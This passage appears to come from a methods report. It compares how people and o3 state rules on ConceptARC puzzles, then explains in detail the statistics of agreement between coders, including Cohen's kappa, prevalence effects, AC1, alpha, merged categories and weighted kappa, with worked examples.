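The ranking of people and o3 depends on which rules count as correct and how unclear rules are scored. If only intended rules count, people are about 12 points ahead of o3 when unclear rules are excluded, but one point behind when unclear rules count as incorrect. If unintended rules also count, o3 is ahead in every row, although its lead is large only when unclear rules count as incorrect. Gaps of one or two points are too small to support any ranking.

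The comparison also depends on the denominator. Among correct grids only, people gave the intended rule more often than o3 (74.0% against 72.7%), even with every unclear rule counted as incorrect. People fall behind o3 in the first row of the table because o3 got slightly more grids right.

Excluding unclear rules seems the fairest of the three choices, because someone who produced the right grid probably had a rule in mind but described it badly. But it assumes that the unclear rules would have divided in the same proportions as the clear ones. Dropping the affected puzzles from the total would also unfairly lower people's result from 67% to 63%, because the original experiment recorded their rules only for right grids, so every dropped puzzle is one they had solved.

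The missing rules also make it impossible to score people on reasoning alone. People could have had the intended rule for anywhere from 54% to 95% of the puzzles, depending on what they would have written for the grids they got wrong and on what the unclear rules meant.

The image puzzles are closer to what people saw, and on those o3 still gave both the right grid and the intended rule for only 98 of 480 (20%), far below even the lowest figure for people.

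### Testing a rule on more grids

Another way to catch a bad rule is to try it on more grids. Beger and colleagues describe a puzzle whose only plausible outputs were a line at the top or a line on the right. The rule o3 gave ignored the feature that decides between them, so it would be right about half the time. A correct answer on a single test grid could therefore come from either chance or understanding, but a rule with a 50% chance of being right on each of ten independent grids would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 times.

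Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They made 1,600, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked them by hand. They tested several newer models, all with downloadable weights, so the results don't show what the strongest current systems can do. They scored only the grids and didn't ask coders to read any rules.

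The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.2%. If every grid had an independent 63.5% chance of success, the model would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if it had found a good rule for some and not for others.

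Failing one grid out of ten doesn't prove that a model had the wrong rule, because a single wrong cell makes a grid incorrect. A model can infer the right rule and still make an error when it writes out the result. It may also produce different rules on different attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran o3 three times on 48 test grids, all three rules got the same label in only 54% of comparable cases, although its overall accuracy was stable.

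Passing every test doesn't prove that a model found the intended rule. In one of the original puzzles, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This worked on the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so only someone who read Claude's rule would have known that it differed from the intended one.

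More examples can rule out some of these shortcuts before testing begins. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model directly on their puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples it did so for 58.3%. They suggest that three examples may have left the model with partial rules or shortcuts, although the extra examples also gave it eight times as much training data.

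## Measuring agreement between two coders on binary labels

The annotators who sorted the stated rules for ConceptARC puzzles agreed on 84.8% of them, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70. Other coefficients correct for chance differently, and on some sets of labels they give almost opposite impressions of how well the same coders agree. With two coders and two labels, percent agreement and all of these coefficients are calculated from four counts.

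### From four counts to kappa

These are the counts from the imaginary study of 200 answers about Anna's keys.

| | Coder 2: correct | Coder 2: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: correct | a = 118 | b = 17 | 135 |
| Coder 1: incorrect | c = 7 | d = 58 | 65 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | N = 200 |

In these symbols, percent agreement (also called observed agreement, pₒ) is

pₒ = (a + d)/N = 176/200 = 0.88.

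Chance agreement, pₑ, is the agreement we would expect if each coder kept the same overall share of "correct" labels but handed them out without looking at the texts. Let p₁ = (a + b)/N be coder 1's share and p₂ = (a + c)/N be coder 2's. Then

pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here p₁ is 0.675 and p₂ is 0.625. Two such coders would both choose "correct" for 42.2% of the answers and both choose "incorrect" for 12.2%, so pₑ is 0.544.

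Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

For Anna's keys, κ = (0.880 − 0.544)/(1 − 0.544) = 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the amount of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement, as 1 − (1 − pₒ)/(1 − pₑ). These coders would have disagreed on about 91 of the 200 answers by chance. They disagreed on 24, which is 26% as many, so kappa is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74.

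### How prevalence changes kappa

Suppose two coders label 100 texts and disagree on ten, with five disagreements in each direction. This could happen whether half the texts are correct or nearly all are.

| | Both "correct" | Only coder 1 "correct" | Only coder 2 "correct" | Both "incorrect" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Skewed set | 88 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 90% | 0.23 |

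In the balanced set, each coder labels 50% of the texts correct. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

In the skewed set, each coder labels 93% of the texts correct. Chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.8698, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.8698)/(1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302/0.1302 = 0.23.

Chance alone would produce 50 disagreements in the balanced set but only 13 in the skewed one. Ten disagreements are therefore far fewer than chance would produce in the balanced set, but only slightly fewer in the skewed one.

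Chance agreement rises slowly at first, then faster, as one label becomes more common than the other. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate that two coders labelling independently would agree on 50% of texts if each labelled half of them "correct", 58% if each labelled 70% "correct", and 82% if each labelled 90% "correct".

The same effect appears with real coders. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has a language model answer questions from retrieved documents. Two annotators checked several aspects of its answers, using source documents that included an anatomy textbook and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The last column gives AC1 (defined below), an alternative to kappa.

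| What the annotators judged | Items | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a retrieved passage was useful (*Alice*) | 150 | 95.3% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Whether the passages supported a statement in the model's answer (anatomy) | 131 | 95.4% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Whether the passages supported a statement in the reference answer (*Alice*) | 30 | 96.7% | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Agreement rises slightly down the table, while kappa falls to zero. Useful and useless passages were both common, but the annotators judged nearly all statements to be supported.

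In the last row, one annotator labelled all 30 statements supported, and the other labelled 29 supported and one unsupported. Chance agreement is therefore 1 × 29/30 + 0 × 1/30 = 29/30, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Kappa is zero whenever one coder uses a single label and the other uses both, however often they agree. If both coders give every text the same label, pₑ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined. Kappa was undefined for Rehman and colleagues when both annotators rated every answer about the anatomy textbook fully relevant.

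### When one coder is stricter

The ten disagreements in the balanced set could also all have gone the same way.

| | Coder 2: correct | Coder 2: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: correct | 45 | 10 |
| Coder 1: incorrect | 0 | 45 |

Coder 1 now reports an accuracy of 55% and coder 2 reports 45%. This ten-point gap would matter to someone using the labels, but kappa hardly changes. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495, so kappa is 0.802 instead of 0.800.

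It even goes up slightly, because coders with different habits would agree less often by chance, so the same observed agreement gets more credit. The increase is larger when there are more disagreements. With 30 disputed texts out of 100 and the agreed labels evenly split, kappa is 0.40 if the disputes are divided equally and 0.45 if coder 2 is the stricter one every time. Rewarding coders for having different standards seems perverse, and Feinstein and Cicchetti made it the second of two "paradoxes" of kappa that they described in 1990. (The first was high agreement with low kappa, as in the skewed set.)

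The kappa formula can be rearranged to show both effects at once. Let G = 2pₒ − 1, let P be the difference between the shares of texts that both coders labelled correct and both labelled incorrect, and let B be the difference between the two coders' shares of "correct" labels. Then

κ = (G − P² + B²)/(1 − P² + B²).

If P and B are both zero, kappa equals G. Kappa falls as P moves away from zero and rises as B moves away from zero. In the skewed set, G is 0.80, P is 0.86 and B is 0, so κ = (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.23. *Kappa Variations*, a guide to the coefficient, calls B the bias index, a name from a 1993 paper by Byrt and colleagues.

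B can help identify the cause of the disputes. If ten disputes were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 times. A one-sided pattern suggests that the coders apply a rule differently, which a clearer codebook might fix. Disputes that go both ways are more likely to come from oversights or from texts that are hard to judge.

The disagreements in the *ragR* study were also one-sided. Its annotators judged 175 statements a model had made about a policy brief on social media, with 95.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.615. Rehman and colleagues don't print the four counts, but only one set fits their rounded figures. In that set, one annotator labelled 15 statements unsupported and the other labelled only seven of those 15 unsupported, so the same annotator was stricter in all eight disagreements.

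### Other definitions of chance

Several other coefficients use the same formula as kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), but calculate pₑ differently. In the table, p is the average of the two coders' shares of "correct" labels, which is 0.93 in the skewed set.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement, pₑ | pₑ in the skewed set | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.870 | 0.23 |
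| Scott's pi | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.870 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for pi, with a small-sample correction | 0.869 | 0.24 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.130 | 0.89 |

Scott's pi, from 1955, assumes that both coders have the same tendency to choose "correct" and estimates it from their pooled labels. Pi equals kappa when both coders label the same share of texts "correct", as they do here, and is lower when the shares differ. If all 30 disagreements went in the same direction, making one coder stricter than the other, kappa would rise to 0.45 while pi would stay at 0.40. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend kappa when the same people label every text and pi when different texts have different coders.

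Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels. Imagine writing all 200 labels from the skewed set on slips of paper and drawing two. For pi, the first slip goes back in the bag before the second draw, and for alpha it stays out. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a simple formula for two coders and two labels:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × x/(n₀n₁),

where n is the total number of labels, x is the number of disputed texts, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "incorrect" and "correct" labels. For the skewed set this is 1 − 199 × 10/(14 × 186) = 0.24. The correction matters only in small samples. In Krippendorff's own example, two observers agree on six of ten items, which gives an alpha of 0.10 and a pi of 0.05. Alpha's main advantage is its range, because it also works with missing labels, more than two coders and graded scores.

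The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) calculates chance agreement as if each coder chose labels by tossing a fair coin. It equals 2pₒ − 1, the G in the rearranged formula, and contains the same information as percent agreement. For example, 90% agreement always gives a PABAK of 0.80, so a paper that reports both is reporting the same finding twice.

AC1 uses a different model of how coders work. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a coder who is sure of a label gets it right and that an unsure coder guesses, choosing either label with equal probability. Agreement counts as chance only if at least one coder guessed, and on those texts the two agree half the time. Guesses can't be observed, so Gwet estimates the share of such texts from how evenly the labels are split, using 4p(1 − p). Chance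 agreement is half of that, 2p(1 − p), which is 0.13 in the skewed set, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13) = 0.89.

The estimate of coin tosses is the weak part of this account. For the balanced set, the estimate is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which would mean that at least one coder was guessing on every text. The coders would then have agreed on about 50% of the texts, but they agreed on 90%. An even split of labels may instead mean that half the texts are correct. Gwet justifies the estimate for sets in which nearly all cases belong to one category. In such sets, many labels of the other category would suggest guessing.

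All five coefficients round to 0.80 for the balanced set. For Anna's keys, where about 65% of the labels are "correct", they range from 0.74 to 0.78. The choice of coefficient matters mostly when one label is rare.

### Agreement on each label separately

Vanbelle and colleagues also describe two figures that show which label the coders agree on. Positive agreement is 2a/(2a + b + c), and negative agreement is 2d/(2d + b + c). In the skewed set,

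positive agreement = 176/186 = 0.95

negative agreement = 4/14 = 0.29.

If you pick one of the 186 "correct" labels in the skewed set at random, there is a 95% chance that the other coder gave the same text the same label. For one of the 14 "incorrect" labels, the chance is 29%. In the balanced set, it is 90% for both labels. Percent agreement is the average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by how common each label is. In the skewed set, positive agreement gets 93% of the weight, so the poor agreement on the rare label has little effect on the average.

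Positive and negative agreement don't correct for chance, so a positive agreement of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. Two coders who each labelled a random 93% of the texts "correct" would reach 0.93 for positive agreement and 0.07 for negative agreement. The real coders reached 0.95 and 0.29. Both values are 23% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which makes their kappa 0.23.

For a study of model reasoning, negative agreement is often the more useful figure, because when a model is right most of the time, researchers want to know about its mistakes. The coders of the skewed set would both report 93% accuracy. But researchers who wanted to analyse the incorrect texts would find that, of the 12 texts that at least one coder had rejected, both had rejected only two.

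### Is a low kappa on skewed labels misleading?

Critics of kappa consider a low value on skewed labels an artefact of the formula. Gwet gives an example in which two raters assess 125 people for a trait. Both say it is present in 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet expects such raters to have high reliability and takes the negative value as a sign that the coefficient has failed.

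The critics' best argument is that kappa can change even when the coders' error rates stay the same. Suppose two coders each mislabel, at random, 2.5% of the correct texts and 2.5% of the incorrect ones. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa would be 0.90 if half the texts were correct and 0.64 if 95% were. The coders are equally careful in both cases, so it would be wrong to read 0.64 as a sign of sloppy work.

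*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) summarises two further complaints about kappa. The first is that two coders may label most texts correct because they recognise that most texts are correct, and kappa can't account for this expertise. The second is that kappa calculates chance agreement as if coders guessed all the time, which is unrealistic.

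Gwet tested the coefficients in a simulation where 95% of cases had the trait and both raters guessed 5% of the time. Kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was less than 1% below it. But Vach and Gerke object that Gwet defined "true reliability" using the same model that produced AC1, so it is unsurprising that AC1 came closest.

Vach and Gerke also object to the formula, which they find counterintuitive because it compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. If two coders label independently and each chooses "correct" with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The formula also allows AC1 to be high for coders who show no ability. If each labels 90% of the texts correct, the lowest possible agreement is 80%, reached when they never reject the same text. In that case AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

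The skewed set has the same problem. Two people who each gave a 1 to a random 93% of the texts would be expected to reach an AC1 of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the coders who read them.

Defenders of kappa see its dependence on prevalence as part of what reliability means. Vanbelle and colleagues define reliability as the ability to tell cases apart within a particular population, which is harder when nearly all the cases are alike. On this view, a low kappa means that the labels provide little evidence that the coders can recognise the rare kind of text, and doesn't imply that the coders were careless. Gwet's two raters never agreed on a case without the trait, so we can't tell from their labels whether they can recognise one.

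One case in the *ragR* study favours the defenders. An automatic judge built on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, labelled the same 175 statements about the policy brief as the two annotators. It agreed with them 93.1% of the time on average, with an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of −0.01. Rehman and colleagues call this agreement very strong and say that a low kappa is expected when nearly all statements are supported. They add, however, that the judge and the annotators seldom picked the same statements as unsupported.

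Skewed labels don't explain all of this, because the annotators had a kappa of 0.615 with each other on the same statements. Given the counts implied by the published figures, a judge that labelled every statement supported would have agreed with the annotators 93.7% of the time, slightly more often than the real judge did. The kappa of −0.01 fairly described the real judge's ability to find unsupported statements, and the AC1 of 0.93 would have misled anyone who wanted to use the judge to find them.

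The results for the 30 statements about *Alice* are more ambiguous. The annotators disagreed on one statement, which is too little evidence to tell whether they could reliably recognise an unsupported one. They may both be excellent at it, but neither the kappa of zero nor the AC1 of 0.97 shows whether they are.

The critics are right that a low kappa on skewed labels doesn't prove that the coding was bad. Finding out whether it was requires more texts with the rare label, and switching to a coefficient that comes out higher doesn't remove that need. Researchers can find them by double-coding extra texts that are likely to be incorrect, such as answers to the hardest questions. They should report agreement on this enriched sample separately, since its kappa won't describe the original set.

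### Verbal bands

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

- 0.00 to 0.20 is slight agreement
- 0.21 to 0.40 is fair
- 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate
- 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial
- 0.81 to 1.00 is almost perfect.

These boundaries are conventions, and no experiment showed that labels become usable at 0.61. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline.

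Vanbelle and colleagues advise against using the scale. How much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for, and a level that is adequate for measuring a recreational runner's heart rate might be dangerous in a hospital. The scale also ignores uncertainty, so an estimate of 0.71 counts as "substantial" whether the lower end of its interval is 0.69 or 0.49.

Researchers also apply the scale to coefficients it wasn't made for. The same ten disagreements in the skewed set would be "fair" agreement by kappa, "substantial" by the prevalence-adjusted kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that researchers shouldn't use these bands for AC1, which is nearly always higher than kappa unless the coders' shares of positive labels are very different.

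### How many texts to code twice

Kappa from a sample of texts is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, produced by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. It is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Kappa Variations* gives a simple formula for the standard error:

SE = √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/(N(1 − pₑ)²)).

For the balanced set with N = 50, this is √(0.09/(50 × 0.25)) = 0.085, so the interval is 0.80 ± 0.17. The simple formula treats pₑ as known exactly. This makes no difference for the balanced set, but it makes the interval for the skewed set much too wide. The table therefore uses the longer formula in Gwet's paper, which also accounts for the uncertainty in pₑ. The table also keeps the proportions in the two sets fixed, even where that would mean half a text in some cells.

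| | 50 texts | 200 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement of 90%, either set | 82% to 98% | 86% to 94% |
| Kappa of 0.80, balanced set | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Kappa of 0.23, skewed set | −0.23 to 0.69 | 0.00 to 0.46 |

With 50 texts from the balanced set, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect. A sample of 50 from the skewed set provides almost no information about kappa, because only about six of those texts would have an "incorrect" label from either coder. Quadrupling the number of texts halves the width of each interval.

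The interval for 50 texts with skewed labels is probably still too narrow. In Gwet's simulation with 95% prevalence and 60 cases, the variance of kappa was 5.9%, but the formula estimated 3.8% on average, making the standard error about a fifth too small. With 100 cases, the formula was nearly right. These formulas also assume that the texts are independent. If several texts answer the same question, the coders may disagree about all of them for the same reason, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formulas estimate.

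Researchers can use the same calculation to plan a study. To estimate kappa to within 0.10, they would need about 140 double-coded texts if the results looked like the balanced set and about 1,050 if they looked like the skewed one. This is a problem for designs in which the second coder labels only 10% of the texts. With 1,000 texts, both coders would label only 100, and a skewed result would have an interval for kappa from −0.09 to 0.56.

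Small agreement studies are common elsewhere too. Vanbelle and colleagues give an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. The obstetricians agree on 17 and have a kappa of 0.69, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.00. Vanbelle and colleagues also warn that some statistical software prints a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. That standard error shouldn't be used for an interval, and the test itself is of little use, since coders who have read the same codebook should do better than chance.

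### What to report

The full table of four counts is the most useful thing to publish. It takes one line, and readers can use it to calculate every coefficient in this section, see whether one coder was stricter, and check how many texts had the rare label. Rehman and colleagues reported figures precise enough to recover the counts for the 175 statements, but rounding usually makes this impossible.

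Researchers should report percent agreement next, followed by one named chance-corrected coefficient with a confidence interval. Cohen's kappa is a sensible default when the same two people label every text. Researchers should choose the coefficient, like a threshold, before they see the results. If one label turns out to be rare, they should also report the positive or negative agreement for that label.

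For the study of Anna's keys, researchers would report the four counts, the 88% agreement, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.83.

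## How merging categories changes measured agreement

In many studies, coders sort texts into three or more categories, and researchers later merge these into "correct" and "incorrect". Agreement on the merged labels can differ a lot from agreement on the original categories. For example, Beger and colleagues' kappa of 0.70 for stated rules covers all their categories, so agreement on whether a rule was the intended one could be higher or lower.

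Merging categories never lowers percent agreement. Labels that matched before a merger still match after it, and some that differed may now match too. Merging everything into one category would give 100% agreement. A rise in percent agreement after a merger is therefore not evidence that the coders did better. Kappa can rise or fall after a merger because it also accounts for chance agreement, which increases as the number of categories falls.

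### Three labels and three ways to merge them

Suppose two coders label 100 explanations wrong, partial or right.

| | Coder 2: wrong | Coder 2: partial | Coder 2: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: wrong | 32 | 2 | 0 | 34 |
| Coder 1: partial | 2 | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| Coder 1: right | 0 | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 34 | 26 | 40 | 100 |

The coders agree on 72 of the 100 texts. Chance agreement is 0.34² + 0.26² + 0.40² = 0.343, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.343)/(1 − 0.343) = 0.57. The researchers can merge any two of the three labels.

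| Labels | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, partial, right | 72% | 34% | 0.57 |
| Partial counts as incorrect | 76% | 52% | 0.50 |
| Partial counts as correct | 96% | 55% | 0.91 |
| Partial against everything else | 72% | 62% | 0.27 |

The last merger shows how well the coders recognise a partial answer, but it is unsuitable for measuring accuracy because it puts right and wrong answers in one category.

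### Why some mergers raise kappa and others lower it

Kappa equals one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to the disagreements expected by chance. Both totals can be split by pair of labels.

| Pair of labels | Actual disagreements | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and partial | 4 | 17.7 | 23% |
| Partial and right | 24 | 20.8 | 115% |
| Wrong and right | 0 | 27.2 | 0% |
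| All pairs | 28 | 65.7 | 43% |

Merging two labels removes their row from the totals of observed disagreements and disagreements expected by chance. Merging "partial" with "right" leaves 4 disagreements where chance would produce 44.9, or 9%, so kappa rises to 0.91. Merging "wrong" with "partial" leaves 24 where chance would produce 48.0, or 50%, so kappa falls to 0.50. A merger raises kappa if the pair's ratio of observed to expected disagreements is above the overall ratio, and lowers it if the pair's ratio is below.

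In *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, Warrens (2010) adapts this test from earlier work by Schouten. He uses it to prove that, with a few exceptions, any set of three or more categories has a pair whose merger raises kappa and a pair whose merger lowers it. The overall ratio is an average of the pairs' ratios, with more weight on pairs that coders would often confuse by chance. Unless all the ratios are equal, at least one must be above the average and at least one below it.

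Warrens's main example comes from Cohen's original data, in which 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa between fathers and mothers was 0.49 with all three descriptions. Merging two of them changed it to 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56, depending on which two he merged. Repeated mergers can have a much larger effect. Kappa was 0.18 in a table that compares the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons in five categories. Warrens raised it to 0.41 with one series of mergers and lowered it to −0.28 with another.

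Merging labels does not always change kappa. If the coders agree on every text, kappa stays at 1 as long as at least two labels remain in use. Kappa also stays the same if the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance is equal for every pair of labels. Suppose two coders label 200 texts, and each uses the three labels 100, 60 and 40 times. In each direction, they disagree 15 times between the first and second labels, 10 times between the first and third, and 6 times between the second and third. Each pair has half the disagreements expected by chance, so kappa is 0.50 before and after any merger. This could happen if both coders recognised the same half of the texts with certainty and labelled the rest at random, with the labels in the same proportions in both halves.

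Warrens states his theorem for any table with at least two unequal, nonzero disagreement counts. That condition is too weak, because the table with 15, 10 and 6 disagreements meets it and the theorem still fails. The ratios must differ, not just the counts. *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values* also describes a condition, again from Schouten, under which merging categories always leaves kappa unchanged.

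Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average*, shows that the original kappa is a weighted average of the kappas from all mergers of the same type, where each weight is one minus that merger's chance agreement. In the example of 100 explanations, the weighted average of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.27 is 0.57. Warrens recommends reporting the kappa for each category against all the others as well as the overall figure. In this example, the separate kappas would show that the coders agree very well on which explanations are wrong (0.91), moderately well on which are fully right (0.50) and poorly on which are partially right (0.27).

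### When a conservative threshold lowers agreement

In the example, 24 of the 28 disagreements are about whether an answer is partial or right. The coders mostly disagree about how complete an answer has to be, such as whether it must mention that Anna didn't see Ben move the keys, and rarely about whether it has any merit.

A conservative criterion counts partial answers as incorrect, so all 24 of these disputes become disputes between correct and incorrect. Kappa falls from 0.57 to 0.50, even though researchers often choose such a criterion as a precaution. Counting partial answers as correct would leave only four disputes. The labels that give 40% accuracy under the conservative criterion are therefore less reliable than those that give 66% under the lenient one.

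The accuracy figure does not show this, because both coders arrive at exactly 40% although they agree on only 28 of the 52 explanations that at least one of them rated fully right.

The conservative criterion could also give the higher kappa if the coders agreed on what a complete answer looks like but disagreed about whether a weak one deserved any credit. A strict threshold lowers agreement only when it falls in the part of the scale where the coders disagree.

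Researchers should not choose a threshold just because it gives the highest kappa. Warrens cautions against improving a scale by statistical criteria alone, because the merged categories may be more reliable but make less sense. If a study is about complete explanations, partial ones should count as incorrect even if coders find them hard to identify. Writing a clearer rule about completeness would be better than changing the threshold. If the new rule settled half of the 24 disputes and left each coder's totals unchanged, kappa under the conservative criterion would rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

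Researchers should calculate kappa for the labels they use in their main result, and publish the full table for the original categories as well.

### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa ignores the order of marks. If one expert gives a proof 7 points and another gives it 6, that counts as a disagreement, exactly as if the second expert had given it 0. Weighted kappa makes larger gaps cost more. Let o(i, j) be the share of texts that get mark i from the first coder and mark j from the second, and let e(i, j) be the share expected by chance. Each combination has a cost w(i, j), which is zero when the marks are the same. Then

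weighted kappa = 1 − Σ w(i, j) o(i, j) / Σ w(i, j) e(i, j).

If every disagreement has the same weight, weighted kappa equals Cohen's kappa. Linear weights use the size of the gap between the two ratings, |i − j|, and quadratic weights use its square, so a three-point gap counts three times as much as a one-point gap with linear weights and nine times as much with quadratic weights. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt define the coefficient with agreement weights between 0 and 1 instead of disagreement weights, which is equivalent.

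In the example with three labels, all 28 disputes are between neighbouring labels and have a weight of 1 each. With linear weights, a dispute between wrong and right would have a weight of 2, so the expected weighted disagreement is 17.7 + 20.8 + 2 × 27.2 = 92.9 and weighted kappa is 1 − 28/92.9 = 0.70. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.81.

Two more invented sets of 100 texts show why this suits ordered marks. The coders agree on 76 texts in each set but disagree about different things.

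| | Disputes between neighbours | Disputes between wrong and right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 24 | 16, plus 8 between neighbours |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Linear weights | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Kappa at either threshold | 0.74 | 0.58 |

(The coders agree on 30 wrong, 16 partial and 30 right texts in one set, and on 28, 20 and 28 in the other. Disputes are equally common in both directions and at both ends of the scale.)

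Ordinary kappa barely distinguishes the two sets. Disputes between neighbouring categories could come from slightly different standards, while a dispute between wrong and right suggests that one coder overlooked a serious error, as often happens with proofs. When the disputes are between wrong and right, both sensible mergers, which combine neighbouring categories, lower kappa. Only the senseless merger of wrong with right would raise it.

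*Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) shows that kappa with linear weights is the average, weighted as before, of the kappas obtained by cutting an ordered scale in two at each possible place. This is why the linear figures in the table match the kappas at the two thresholds. In the original example, 0.70 is the weighted average of 0.50 and 0.91. For marks from 0 to 7, linearly weighted kappa would average the kappas at all seven thresholds, much as the mean mark combines the accuracies at all seven.

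Weighted kappa therefore can't replace a kappa calculated at the threshold a study uses. In the example, the coders' weighted kappa on the three labels is 0.70 or 0.81, depending on the weights, but their kappa is only 0.50 when partial counts as incorrect. Both sets of weights depend only on how far apart two labels are, not on whether the threshold falls between them. The choice of weights is also somewhat arbitrary, so researchers should state it. Merging categories can change weighted kappa too. *Additive kappa can be increased by combining adjacent categories* (Warrens, 2015) deals with this problem for one family of weighted kappas, and in the example, counting partial answers as correct raises the linearly weighted kappa from 0.70 to 0.91.

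### Agreement on texts that models wrote

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report how often two coders agreed on the same answers when using five labels and when using two. They asked Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, questions that contained a falsehood, such as one about the population of London, "capital of France". In 25 cases where the model went along with the falsehood, they removed the internal signal for the false name and had the model answer again. The coders then labelled each new answer as corrected, partial, unchanged, degraded or already correct.

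The readers chose the same one of five labels for 68% of the answers (kappa 0.54). With the labels merged into two, corrected and not corrected, they agreed on 84% (kappa 0.68). One passage in the paper gives a kappa of 0.45 for the five labels, but the abstract, the discussion and the appendix all give 0.54. Davide and Collovà conclude that readers can't reliably separate partial, unchanged and degraded answers with this rubric, and they base their results on the two-label version.

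The merger conservatively counted a partial correction as no correction, yet kappa rose. The percentages imply eight disagreements between coders with five labels and four with two, so half of the original disagreements were between labels that the merger combined as "not corrected".

In an earlier round, one of the two annotators was a language model. The model and the human agreed more than the two humans did when there were two labels (kappa 0.76 against 0.68) but less when there were five (0.42 against 0.54). The number of labels determined which pair looked more reliable, although 25 answers are too few to settle the comparison. The labels concerned whether an answer stated the right fact, so the study is not direct evidence about reasoning text.

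In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stop reasoning in their visible output when told to answer directly. Five annotators read 402 texts that models had written before their final answers, and labelled each one generic, a paraphrase of the question, relevant but without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.873 for the five labels and 0.948 when every label except explicit reasoning was merged into one category. Disagreement fell from about 13% of the level expected by chance to about 5%.

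However, the annotators judged whether a text contained reasoning, not whether the reasoning was correct, so even a single false deduction counted as explicit reasoning. Judging whether reasoning is present is probably easier than judging whether an explanation is complete or a proof is valid, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of correctness labels. Weighted kappa is also a poor fit for the five labels because they have no natural order.

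Graded proofs are better suited to weighted kappa. Two experts marked the 48 solutions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* from 0 to 7. Their marks matched exactly on 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%, close to the 87.5% that Ma and colleagues found for ProofBench. Kappa with quadratic weights was 0.76. These proofs are reasoning text, but people made them by inserting errors into correct solutions, so they may not contain the kinds of mistakes models make.

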